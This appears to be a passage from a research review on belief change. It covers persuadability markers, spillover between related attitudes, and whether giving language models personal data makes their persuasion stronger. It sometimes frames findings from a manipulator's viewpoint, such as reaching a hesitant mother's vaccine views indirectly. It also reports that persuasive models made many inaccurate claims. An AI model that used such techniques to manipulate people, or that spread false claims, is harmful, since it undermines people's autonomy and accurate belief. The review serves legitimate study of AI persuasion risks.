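Need for cognition is not a general marker either, because another study found the opposite of what Talk2AI found. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. People with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

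Both results could be right. Someone who enjoys thinking can find the mistake in an argument about probability. In a conversation about climate change, where there may be no single answer, the same person may engage more deeply and feel more influenced. If so, a persuader who used need for cognition to choose targets would choose well on some subjects and badly on others. The results could also differ because Jones and colleagues recorded whether people changed their answers, while Carrillo and colleagues relied on self-reports.

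Jones and colleagues did find that trust matters when people have a reason for it. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted an AI with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong AI still persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. People's trust in a particular AI therefore depends on their experience with it and on whether they can check its advice. A persuader may do better by building that trust than by looking for people who trust AI in general.

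### Belief in one conspiracy theory as a sign of openness to others

People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, even about unrelated events. In 1994 the psychologist Ted Goertzel proposed that such beliefs form a closed system in which each supports the rest. If he was right, believing that COVID vaccines contain microchips would make someone more open to other conspiracy theories.

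A simpler explanation for the clustering is that some people may have what psychologists call conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to suspect that powerful groups are plotting in secret. This tendency could lead them to accept several theories without any of those theories leading to another. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, criticises Goertzel's idea and notes that Sutton and Douglas, two psychologists who study conspiracy beliefs, have also recognised problems with it.

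To separate the explanations, researchers have to follow the same people over time, as Williams, Marques and colleagues did in *Does developing a belief in one conspiracy theory* (2025). They surveyed 498 people in Australia and New Zealand every month for seven months, then ran a second study with 978 people in those countries and the UK for 13 months. They compared each person's beliefs with that person's usual level, to test whether someone who believes one theory more than usual in one month tends to believe another more than usual in the next. A stable conspiracy mentality can't produce that pattern, because it is part of the person's usual level.

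On average, a rise in belief in one conspiracy theory predicted a later rise in belief in others, but the later rise was very small, usually just hundredths of one step where the answers ran over five steps (Dolan, 2025, *New research supports the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking*). In the first study, the average of the 90 effects of one theory on another was significant, but no individual effect was significant after correction for the number of tests. In the second study, one individual effect was significant.

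Even these small effects may not be causal. Someone who starts following a new online channel could come to believe one theory in March and another in April because the channel promoted both. An earlier study, described by Medical Xpress in *COVID-19 conspiracy theories could be a 'gateway' to belief in more conspiracies* (2022), has the same weakness because the researchers did not randomly assign the first belief. In that study, Americans who believed more strongly in COVID conspiracy theories later believed more strongly that the 2020 election was fraudulent, even after the researchers allowed for people's initial tendency to believe such theories.

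The clustering is therefore more useful for guessing what someone already believes than for predicting what they will come to believe. A persuader could still use it to look for people with a strong conspiracy mentality, who are more likely to accept even theories that researchers have made up. But only an experiment could show that such people are more persuadable, and they might respond differently to a message from a health agency than to a new conspiracy theory. Believers can also change their minds, since conversations with AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

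### Whether any marker works across topics

A persuader would like to find people who are easy to influence on many subjects. Most of these studies can't show whether such people exist, because each participant dealt with only one topic. In Talk2AI, adding stable differences between individuals to the second statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from 17% to 55%, so people who reported a lot of change one week tended to do so in other weeks. But they discussed the same topic with the same language model each time. They might have been easy to influence in general, or only on that topic, or they might just have tended to give high ratings.

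Network dissonance was the most consistent of these measures, predicting change about equally well for genetically modified food and vaccines. But each participant was asked about only one topic, and the measure predicted change whether or not people received a message. A persuader would also have to measure dissonance separately for each topic, since a person's beliefs about vaccines can conflict even when their beliefs about food don't.

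*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* comes closest to a test across topics, because its participants considered four topics. The only feature whose effect on persuasion was significant after correction was whether the model argued against the person's party. That result needs replication, because the researchers had expected party to make little difference, their pilot study had suggested the opposite pattern, and the effect was not significant after correction when they analysed conversations with and without instructions separately.

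Even if the result holds up, party would not identify people who are easy to persuade in general. A Democrat would be harder to persuade with a conservative argument about taxes and easier to persuade with a liberal one. A better test of general persuadability would be to give the same people randomly assigned messages on many topics, then check whether those who seemed responsive on some topics also showed larger treatment effects on the rest.

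## When one belief changes, do related beliefs change too?

A mother who refuses to discuss vaccines may still be willing to talk about genetically modified food. Parents who prefer natural things tend to oppose the COVID vaccine, so an article that convinced her modified food is safe might also make her worry a little less about the vaccine. Persuaders could then use a topic people are willing to discuss to influence their views on a related topic they avoid.

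The value of this indirect route depends on what might be called the spillover share: the change in the related belief divided by the change in the belief that the message targets. If the article moves her view of modified food by 10 points and her view of the vaccine by 2, the share is 20%. The indirect route beats a message about vaccines when:

effect on the easy belief × spillover share > effect of a direct message on the hard belief

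Suppose a leaflet about vaccines would move her view of the vaccine by 1 point. The article would move it by 2 points if the share is 20%, but by only half a point if the share is 5%. If she would throw the leaflet away unread, any spillover from the article is an improvement.

A belief map does not contain this number, because the share measures dynamic rather than static constraint. Estimating it takes an experiment.

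### A test with newspaper articles

Coppock and Green designed their experiments around a causal model with four parts. Applied to the mother, these are:

- Z_A, information about one issue, such as the article on modified food
- Y_A, her attitude to that issue
- Y_B, her attitude to a related issue, such as the vaccine
- I, her belief system, which nobody can observe directly (it might be a broad preference for natural things)

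The researchers decide at random who reads the article. The article could change Y_B in three ways. It could change the belief system, which shapes both attitudes. It could change Y_A, which then changes Y_B. Or it could affect Y_B directly, because something in it is also relevant to vaccines. Coppock and Green count only the route through the belief system as dynamic constraint.

Their assumptions allow 32 combinations of these causal arrows. If the article changes attitude Y_A but not attitude Y_B, only three combinations fit, and the effect doesn't pass through the belief system in any of them. If both attitudes change, the experiment can't show which route the effect took. The design can therefore provide good evidence against dynamic constraint, but only ambiguous evidence for it.

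In the main experiment, people read one of four published opinion pieces or none. The pieces took libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the financial industry. All criticised government waste or interference in markets, so a reader shocked by how long veterans wait for a doctor might have applied the same criticism to taxes. Everyone then answered four questions on each issue.

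Two samples came from the general public, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a site where people do small tasks for pay) and the survey company Lucid. The third consisted of "elites" (congressional staff, journalists, political professionals and people who work in finance). The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Sample | Average correlation between opinions on different issues | Effect on the article's own issue | Effect on the other issues |
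|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk (3,001) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Lucid (2,524) | 0.00 | 0.245 | −0.02 |
| Elites (2,181) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Of the 48 effects on targeted issues, 39 were significant. Only nine of the 144 effects on other issues were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained so after correction for the number of tests. A month later, the effects on targeted issues had faded somewhat but were still significant, and they had not spread to other issues.

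Coppock and Green reported a spillover share of 1.4% across all three samples. *Errata*, a list of corrections to their paper, changes this to −1.7% but leaves the 95% confidence interval at −8% to 6%. Both estimates are compatible with no spillover.

The articles' effects did not seem to spread to other issues even among the elites, whose opinions were more consistent across issues than the public's. But this result is weaker than it looks, because a correlation of 0.22 is modest and the confidence interval for the elites' spillover share runs from −26% to 26%. A quarter of the effect could have spread to other issues without the researchers detecting it.

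### Issues that are closer together

Coppock and Green also tested issues with more obvious connections. They asked participants whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians. For a random half, the question specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. This wording raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale among 1,087 people, and by 0.41 points in a replication with 2,954.

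Participants then answered four questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer. Answers to all these questions correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, but the extra words had little effect on answers to the later four. Only one of the eight effects was significant, and it was opposite to the expected direction. In the replication, people became slightly less willing to excuse officials with religious objections from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples.

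However, the extra words changed the meaning of the question, so people may have answered differently without changing their minds. Someone could have believed all along that religious employers deserve an exemption and other employers don't. In that case, there was no change in attitude that could affect related beliefs. The estimates also don't rule out moderate spillover. In the replication, the effect on support for a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage was 0.05 points, but the confidence interval extends to about 0.22, half the size of the direct effect.

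Another experiment repeated a study by the political scientists Kris-Stella Trump and Ariel White, who showed people a graph of income inequality in the United States, scaled to make the rise look dramatic. The graph increased the share of people who believed that inequality had risen, by 26 percentage points in the original study and 23 in the replication. Belief that the economic system is fair fell by 0.18 and 0.07 standard deviations, but neither fall was statistically significant.

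Coppock and Green treat this as further evidence against dynamic constraint, but the results are consistent with either no spillover or quite a lot. Both falls are in the expected direction. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a fall of 0.10, with a confidence interval that only just includes zero. Since only about a quarter of people changed their belief about inequality, that average could mean a fall of 0.4 among those who did.

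### Evidence that change spreads to nearby attitudes

Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found that changing one attitude can change others. They surveyed Americans, built a network of the sample's attitudes and used it to predict which attitudes would change in two experiments. In one (3,004 people), they tried to change attitudes to terrorism or banking, and in the other (2,999 people), attitudes to crime or banking, while control groups received no such treatment. The targeted attitudes changed and so did others, and those closer to the target in the network typically changed more.

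In a podcast interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Brandt said that these further changes were "not big". He described them as secondary effects of persuasion that already tends to be weak.

The newspaper experiment doesn't rule out small changes in related attitudes, because Coppock and Green averaged over all the untargeted issues. Suppose an article moves its own issue by 10 points, one related issue by 1.5 points and two distant issues not at all. The three other issues move by 0.5 points on average. That is a spillover share of 5%, which is within Coppock and Green's confidence interval, but the share for the related issue alone is 15%. Their four issues were also almost uncorrelated among the public, so a network of the public's attitudes would have predicted hardly any spillover between them.

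The harder disagreement is over whether a change in one attitude causes others to change. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt report that changes in the targeted attitude generally accounted for the changes in other attitudes. But they randomised only the treatment, so the change in the targeted attitude may not have caused the other changes. A message about terrorism, for example, could affect people's views on defence spending directly rather than through their views on terrorism.

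A persuader might not care how a message works, as long as it can avoid the difficult subject. But if the article on modified food can change the mother's view of the vaccine only by pointing out that the government also tests vaccines for safety, she may stop reading at that sentence.

Strong links between beliefs do not guarantee large spillovers either. Brandt said in the Niskanen Center interview that in his simulations, connected attitudes can keep one another from changing. Suppose the mother's view of the vaccine is the average of ten other beliefs, including her view of modified food. If her view of modified food rises by 10 points, her view of the vaccine rises by only 1 point, because the other nine beliefs stay the same.

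### Pointing out the connection

People may also fail to update a related belief because they don't think of it. Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, expresses this idea as a trade-off between the discomfort of inconsistency and the effort of looking for it. A person brings belief B into line with belief A only if:

λ(A − B)² > c × k

A and B are the strengths of the two beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1. λ is how much inconsistency bothers the person, and k is the effort of searching through related beliefs. The factor c is normally 1 but is lower when something points out the connection. Suppose the beliefs are 0.4 apart, λ is 1 and k is 0.25. The discomfort is 0.4², or 0.16, which is less than the effort of 0.25, so the person doesn't change B. A hint that reduces c to 0.5 lowers the effort to 0.125, which is less than the discomfort, so the person changes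 B.

Keskintürk tested this in a preregistered experiment with 2,414 Americans. Some saw a graph of income inequality, and others saw an animation about social mobility (people's chances of moving up or down the economic ladder). Half of the people in these groups also read a sentence saying that some experts think the two issues may be linked. The information changed beliefs about its own subject but had no significant effect on beliefs about the other, whether or not people read that sentence.

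In the groups that read the hint, the estimated effects on the other beliefs were in the expected direction but very imprecise, so the hint may have helped a little. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems*, the preprint about this experiment, describes the other beliefs as unaffected, which is too strong for these groups.

Participants then saw their own answers about inequality and mobility, and most considered them consistent. That is reasonable, because inequality can rise while people still have a good chance of moving up. So a persuader who thinks two beliefs go together can't assume that the other person does too.

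Explicitly accusing people of inconsistency worked better. Coppock and Green found people who said they wanted a smaller government but also more spending on education, and pointed out the conflict to a random half. Those people then favoured less spending in five other areas, such as defence and foreign aid, by about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants had also stated beforehand a principle that covered all five areas, so the approach would help a persuader only if the target already holds a principle that supports the desired conclusion.

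Coppock and Green suggest that politicians come to hold consistent opinions because party leaders, interest groups and commentators criticise them when they stray. If so, opinions can become strongly correlated without any politician reasoning from one issue to the next.

Published studies may also make spillover look more common than it is. Keskintürk writes that nearly everyone who runs such an experiment leaves the results unpublished, usually after finding no effect or one that is hard to interpret.

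### Two apparent exceptions

Coppock and Green mention one exception among earlier studies. In a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, canvassers talked to voters about transgender rights, and the conversations changed opinions about gay rights as well. The two subjects are so close that the conversations may have affected both opinions directly, since a voter who thinks about what it is like to face prejudice can apply the thought to either group. Opinions about transgender rights were also probably the harder of the two to change, so the result does not show that changing opinions on an easy subject changes them on a hard one.

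The more surprising exception involves conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Some then talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to refute the theory, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. The conversations averaged about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief in the chosen theory fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale in the treatment group than in the control group.

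Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in the theories a participant had not discussed fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. This 4.7-point difference implies a spillover share of 28%, far above any in the newspaper experiment. Two months later, the treatment group's belief in these theories was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

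Those are the originally published figures. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued a correction that, among other changes, reduced the first experiment's sample from 774 to 748. They still report in the corrected abstract that belief in unrelated theories fell. But only the first of the two main experiments included the 15 theories, so this spillover needs replication.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) have since replicated the direct effect in experiments with 2,193 people, reported in *Just the Facts*. The AI still reduced belief in the chosen theory when it sent only one message, and when participants knew that it would try to change their minds. The effect was much smaller when the AI was told not to use facts and arguments. The experiments mainly measured belief in the chosen theory, so they do not settle whether the effect spreads to other beliefs. If the effect depends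 on facts and arguments, spillover is also harder to explain, because facts about the Moon landings are not evidence about vaccines.

Seeing one theory refuted may make people less inclined to suspect secret plots in general. This would be dynamic constraint, with conspiracy mentality as the belief system. But the AI in the 2024 experiments also encouraged critical thinking, and participants could have applied that advice directly to other theories. Some may also have guessed that the researchers wanted lower ratings, although that would not easily explain a change that lasted two months.

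The result may not apply to beliefs that have less in common than conspiracy theories do. It is also about people giving up false beliefs. Someone who wanted to use one conspiracy theory to spread others would need belief in one to increase belief in the others, and Williams and colleagues found only tiny increases of that kind in their monthly surveys.

### Why a map of a population may not describe one person

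Suppose one parent rates natural food at 80 and the COVID vaccine at 20, and another rates them at 20 and 80. Across these two people, the correlation between the ratings is −1. Over the next year, the first parent's rating of natural food falls to 60, but her rating of the vaccine stays at 20. A single survey could not have shown that one of her opinions would change without the other, because it only captures how opinions differ between people.

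*Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems* (Brandt and Morgan, 2022) compared how beliefs correlate across people with how they correlate within the same person over time, using surveys that followed Dutch and American participants for six months to ten years. The correlations across people were larger, and some had the opposite sign. Correlations from a single survey mostly resembled those across people. In the Niskanen Center interview, Brandt said these correlations show where the dividing lines in society are, rather than how attitudes connect inside someone's head. The Debate.org map has the same limitation.

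Brandt maps one person's beliefs by asking that person how they are connected. In his "conceptual similarity task", participants imagine that they, or an average American, support one policy and rate how likely it is that the same person would support another. Covering 10 or 11 attitudes takes between 70 and 100 ratings, which Brandt admits is boring, so a stranger would struggle to persuade the mother to do it.

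The resulting maps differ between people. For most participants, attitudes to the political parties had the most connections, but Brandt estimated that something else had the most for about 40%. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) used the task in four studies with a total of 2,530 Americans. Attitudes that were central to a person's map were more stable over time, but the evidence was mixed on whether people with more interconnected maps had more stable attitudes.

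These personal maps show which opinions someone thinks go together, and this partly reflects what they know about how other people vote. A mother might know that people who avoid genetically modified food tend to distrust vaccines, even if her own opinions on the two aren't connected. Cassario and Brandt acknowledge that their theory assumes causal links they did not test.

A population map can still be useful for predicting averages. The network that Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt used to predict spillover described their whole sample, not each participant. But an average says little about who changed. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change*, break the average change in a population into three parts:

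average change = R × S × D

R is the proportion of people who changed, S is how far they moved on average, and D is the proportion of changers who moved up minus the proportion who moved down. An average spillover of 1 point could mean that everyone moved up by 1 point (1 × 1 × 1), that one person in 20 moved up by 20 points (0.05 × 20 × 1), or that 60% of people moved by 5 points, two-thirds of them up and one-third down (0.6 × 5 × 1/3). In simulations, Keskintürk and colleagues were able to narrow down which of these patterns were plausible, but they could reliably identify who had changed only under very limited conditions.

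### What a correlation can support

A correlation between two opinions justifies guessing one from the other. It is also a reasonable starting point for deciding where to look for spillover, since closely related attitudes are more likely to change than loosely related ones, but it does not indicate how much they will change.

With a spillover share of 6%, the top of Coppock and Green's confidence interval, a message that reduced naturalism by 0.3 standard deviations would raise support for the vaccine by only 0.018 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 48,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Someone who mistook Weisman and Gibson's correlation of −0.52 between naturalism and vaccine support for cause and effect would expect the same message to raise support by about 0.16.

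If 6% of the change in the easy belief carries over to the hard one, the indirect route is better only if the easy belief moves more than about 17 times as far as a direct message would move the hard one. At 28%, the figure from the conspiracy experiment, it has to move about 3.6 times as far. That is plausible for someone who dismisses every direct argument, but a persuader would have to run an experiment to find the percentage for the beliefs in question.

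A persuader could also use the mother's opinion of modified food without trying to change it. An argument about the vaccine can start from what she already thinks about food, so that only her view of the vaccine has to change.

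## Does tailoring a message to the person make it more persuasive?

An argument about the vaccine is tailored if it starts from what the mother thinks about food. Tailoring is worth the effort only if it changes her view more than the argument the persuader would use on anyone. That general argument is now hard to improve on, because current language models are very persuasive even when they know nothing about a person in advance.

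### How persuasive models are without personal data

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a model or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the models to provide information rather than to fit their arguments to a profile of the person.

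The humans had strong incentives and, in most groups, time to prepare. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. Most later came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Persuader | Effect compared with the control group, in points |
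|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Language models | about 13 |

The models seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims also predicted which groups of humans were most persuasive.

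In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This is only weak evidence about whether tailoring helps, because the persuaders chose their own approach.

In the fourth experiment, people who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave Save the Children 21p more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years gave 7p more than the control group.

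Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

Language models also persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. In the first, chatbots increased the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real video advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots had more time to make their case and typically wrote about 600 words. Their effect varied somewhat by model, from 18.8 points for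 Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These results favor AI more than the earlier evidence did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Several of those studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single short message.

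### Comparing the same model with and without the data

To measure what tailoring adds, researchers have to give one model the same topic and instructions throughout, and decide at random whether it also receives the person's data. The result is:

gain from tailoring = effect with the person's data − effect without the data

Other comparisons can make tailoring look better than it is. If a model with personal data is more persuasive than a human without it, the model might have been more persuasive without the data too. Comparing a message that suits someone with one written for a different type of person is also misleading, because the mismatched message may persuade less than a general one. Suppose a general leaflet would move the mother by 5 points, one written for her by 6 and one written for her opposite by 3. The leaflet written for her does 3 points better than the mismatched one,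 but only 1 point better than the general one, and that 1 point is the gain from tailoring.

The best-known positive result reflects both the use of personal data and the use of an AI. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued for a randomly assigned side, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how much each condition changed the odds that a person agreed more with their opponent after the debate, compared with debating a human who had no data.

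| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81% increase in odds would turn a 50% chance into about 64%. But the gain from tailoring is the difference between the last two rows. GPT-4 with the data had 48.7% higher odds than GPT-4 without it (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%). The article originally described this difference as significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that changed the figure to P = 0.07, and they now say that the comparison cannot by itself show that personal data helped.

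Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from tailoring. Its best estimate of that benefit is still large. Other researchers have treated the 81% as if it measured the effect of tailoring. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as part of "a consensus on the decisive role of personalization". That paper's own experiment used tailored messages for every model, so it can't show what tailoring added.

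### Ads written for a personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported that personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalised ones. Its seven small experiments included 1,788 people in total. Most tested whether people preferred messages written for their own type, for example whether extraverts liked an iPhone ad written for "extraverted and enthusiastic" people more than introverts did.

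Messages matched to a person's personality were often more persuasive. Matching worked fairly consistently for extraversion and openness, but not for agreeableness. Appeals for climate action also worked better on people who shared the moral values in the appeal, though only for three of the five values tested.

These experiments mostly compared well-matched messages with poorly matched ones, and asked people how persuasive they found a message rather than whether it had changed their minds. In a stricter test, each of 320 people saw only one version of an iPhone ad and one version of a climate speech. They rated matching messages as more effective but weren't willing to pay significantly more for the phone or donate significantly more to the politician.

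Only the last experiment, with 297 people, compared tailored ads with general ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for Nike trainers and a weekend in Rome to suit each person's most pronounced trait. That is the right kind of comparison, but results from ads like these may not apply to arguments about vaccines. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political ads and found a small advantage for those that matched the reader's personality, but it also relied on ratings of persuasiveness.

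Whether tailoring appears to work can depend on what the tailored message is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity appeals written for the reader's kind of person (matched), appeals written for a different kind (mismatched) and general appeals. Mismatched appeals consistently did worst, while matched appeals raised more than general ones in one experiment but not in the other. Comparing only matched with mismatched appeals would have made tailoring seem to work in both experiments.

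### Larger tests with political opinions

Studies that measured changes in political opinion have found little or no gain from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages for 8,587 people, tailoring some people's messages to their demographic data while they took the survey. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not significantly more persuasive than the others. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on controversial American issues, in which customised messages were also not clearly better than a general one.

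*Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) points out that the statistically non-significant result in Hackenburg and Margetts's own study does not prove that tailoring is useless. The study tested one model and one way of instructing it, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected later experiments to find some benefit.

A much larger study did find one, and it was small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. The three experiments involved 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

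- They gave the model the person's opinion on the issue, as a score from 0 to 100, and the person's written reasons for it.
- They trained models on earlier persuasive conversations that came with those opinions and reasons, plus nine further facts such as age, ideology and party.
- They trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best, and gave it the same information about the person.

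Averaged across all three methods, tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), an increase of about 5%. No method in any of the experiments added more than 1 point. Several other changes added more:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using the person's data | 0.43 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computing power (estimate) | 1.59 |
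| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Having a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94–3.60 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of one from August 2024 | 3.50 |

These gains don't simply add up, because their starting points differ. In relative terms, instructions raised persuasion by up to 27%, and extra training after a model's initial training raised it by up to 51%. The researchers also estimated that combining the most effective options would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

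An instruction to use facts may not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1's persuasive effect fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

The small size of the gain from tailoring also helps explain why other studies did not detect it. Suppose people's final ratings have a standard deviation of about 15 points after allowing for their initial opinions. An experiment would then need about 19,000 people who receive tailored messages and 19,000 who receive untailored ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. If Hackenburg and Margetts had split their 8,587 people into only two equal groups, they would have had about a one in four chance of detecting it. Their result is therefore compatible with the small gain in the larger study, though not with a gain of several points.

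A gain of 0.43 points could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached millions of people at almost no extra cost. The gain could also be larger than average for a few people, but the researchers interpret the result as support for theories that people mostly respond to the same messages in similar ways. Similar responses would limit the value of tailoring, as they limit the value of selection.

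### Choosing among messages that already exist

A campaign can also tailor without writing anything new, by testing several ads and showing each group the one that persuades it most. Tappin and colleagues did this with ads about American policy issues in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (2023). Matching ads to groups was more persuasive than other strategies, but mainly on one of the two issues in their first study. Sorting people by more than one characteristic had no detectable further benefit. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite the paper among studies that found limited, context-dependent or no benefit from personalisation.

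This method relies on measured treatment effects. GPT-4 instead has to predict what will persuade a 45-year-old Democrat with a degree, and models are poor at predicting how effects differ between people. A campaign that can afford the tests may therefore gain more by targeting a few broad groups than by using a detailed profile of each voter, but it would have to repeat the tests for each new issue.

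### Persuasive facts that are often wrong

Even if facts persuade better than tailoring does, more persuasive AI may not leave people better informed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims made by the models in their experiments and rated 81% of them as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% of them were accurate. At those rates, it would make nine or ten inaccurate claims in the first kind of conversation and about two in the second.

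The false claims did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either, once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. A model may make false claims because it runs out of good evidence when it tries to produce a lot of evidence quickly.

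In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, however, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). The mother can inspect and reject any single reason a chatbot gives her, but she can't check 25 in a nine-minute conversation.

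### Why the studies disagree

*Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence on tailoring as divided. Much of the division comes from what researchers measured. People often say that a message written for their type is more persuasive, but experiments that compare their opinions before and after reading it find smaller gains or none. The paper also describes studies of charity chatbots in which emotional language and a distinct personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings of a message's effectiveness may overstate its real effect.

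The type of data might matter too. Age, sex and party reveal little about why someone holds an opinion. A model given only the information that the mother is 38 and has a degree can't determine whether she worries about side effects or distrusts drug companies, and those concerns call for different answers.

But better data has not led to large gains so far. The models in the *Levers* study had people's actual opinions and the reasons they gave in their own words, yet tailoring added less than a point. The AI that reduced conspiracy beliefs in Costello and colleagues' 2024 experiments also had each person's own account of the theory, but the comparison with the control group doesn't show how much that account helped.

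A model without data about a person can also learn about them during the conversation. If the mother says in her first message that the vaccine was rushed, the model can discuss how the trials were run, whether or not it has her profile. Comparing models with and without data then measures only the value of knowing about her worry one message earlier. People in the *Levers* study exchanged an average of seven rounds of messages, so the 0.43 points probably understate the full value of adapting to a person, whether from a profile or from what they say.

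This can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant gain from tailoring when GPT-4 sent a single message and had no replies to learn from. Learning about the person also takes time. In the *Levers* study, drawing out people's views before arguing and appealing to their moral values both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible, perhaps because these strategies left less room for evidence.

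Two unusual features of Salvi and colleagues' experiment could have made personal data more useful. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to be selective about its arguments. Participants defended a randomly assigned side, so what they wrote revealed little about their real opinions.

A model that can make 37 claims is likely to include one that appeals to the listener, even without tailoring. If one argument in ten would appeal to the mother, a model that knows nothing about her has a 10% chance of appealing to her with a single argument, but an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one that does among 20 independent arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why conversations with more claims are more persuasive, though their data can't separate it from other explanations. If this explanation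 is right, tailoring should help most in short messages, such as advertisements and texts, and least in long conversations.

### Tailoring to predicted beliefs

No published study appears to have tested messages tailored to a profile of predicted beliefs, which is how people fear belief maps would be used. Existing experiments tailored messages to demographics, personality scores or opinions that people had stated themselves. Stated opinions are better information than predicted ones, so the small gain in the *Levers* study gives some reason to expect little from tailoring to predictions. But that study gave the models each person's opinion on the issue under discussion, not a wide range of related beliefs. Someone who knew what the mother thinks about food and drug companies might find arguments that her opinion of the vaccine would not suggest.

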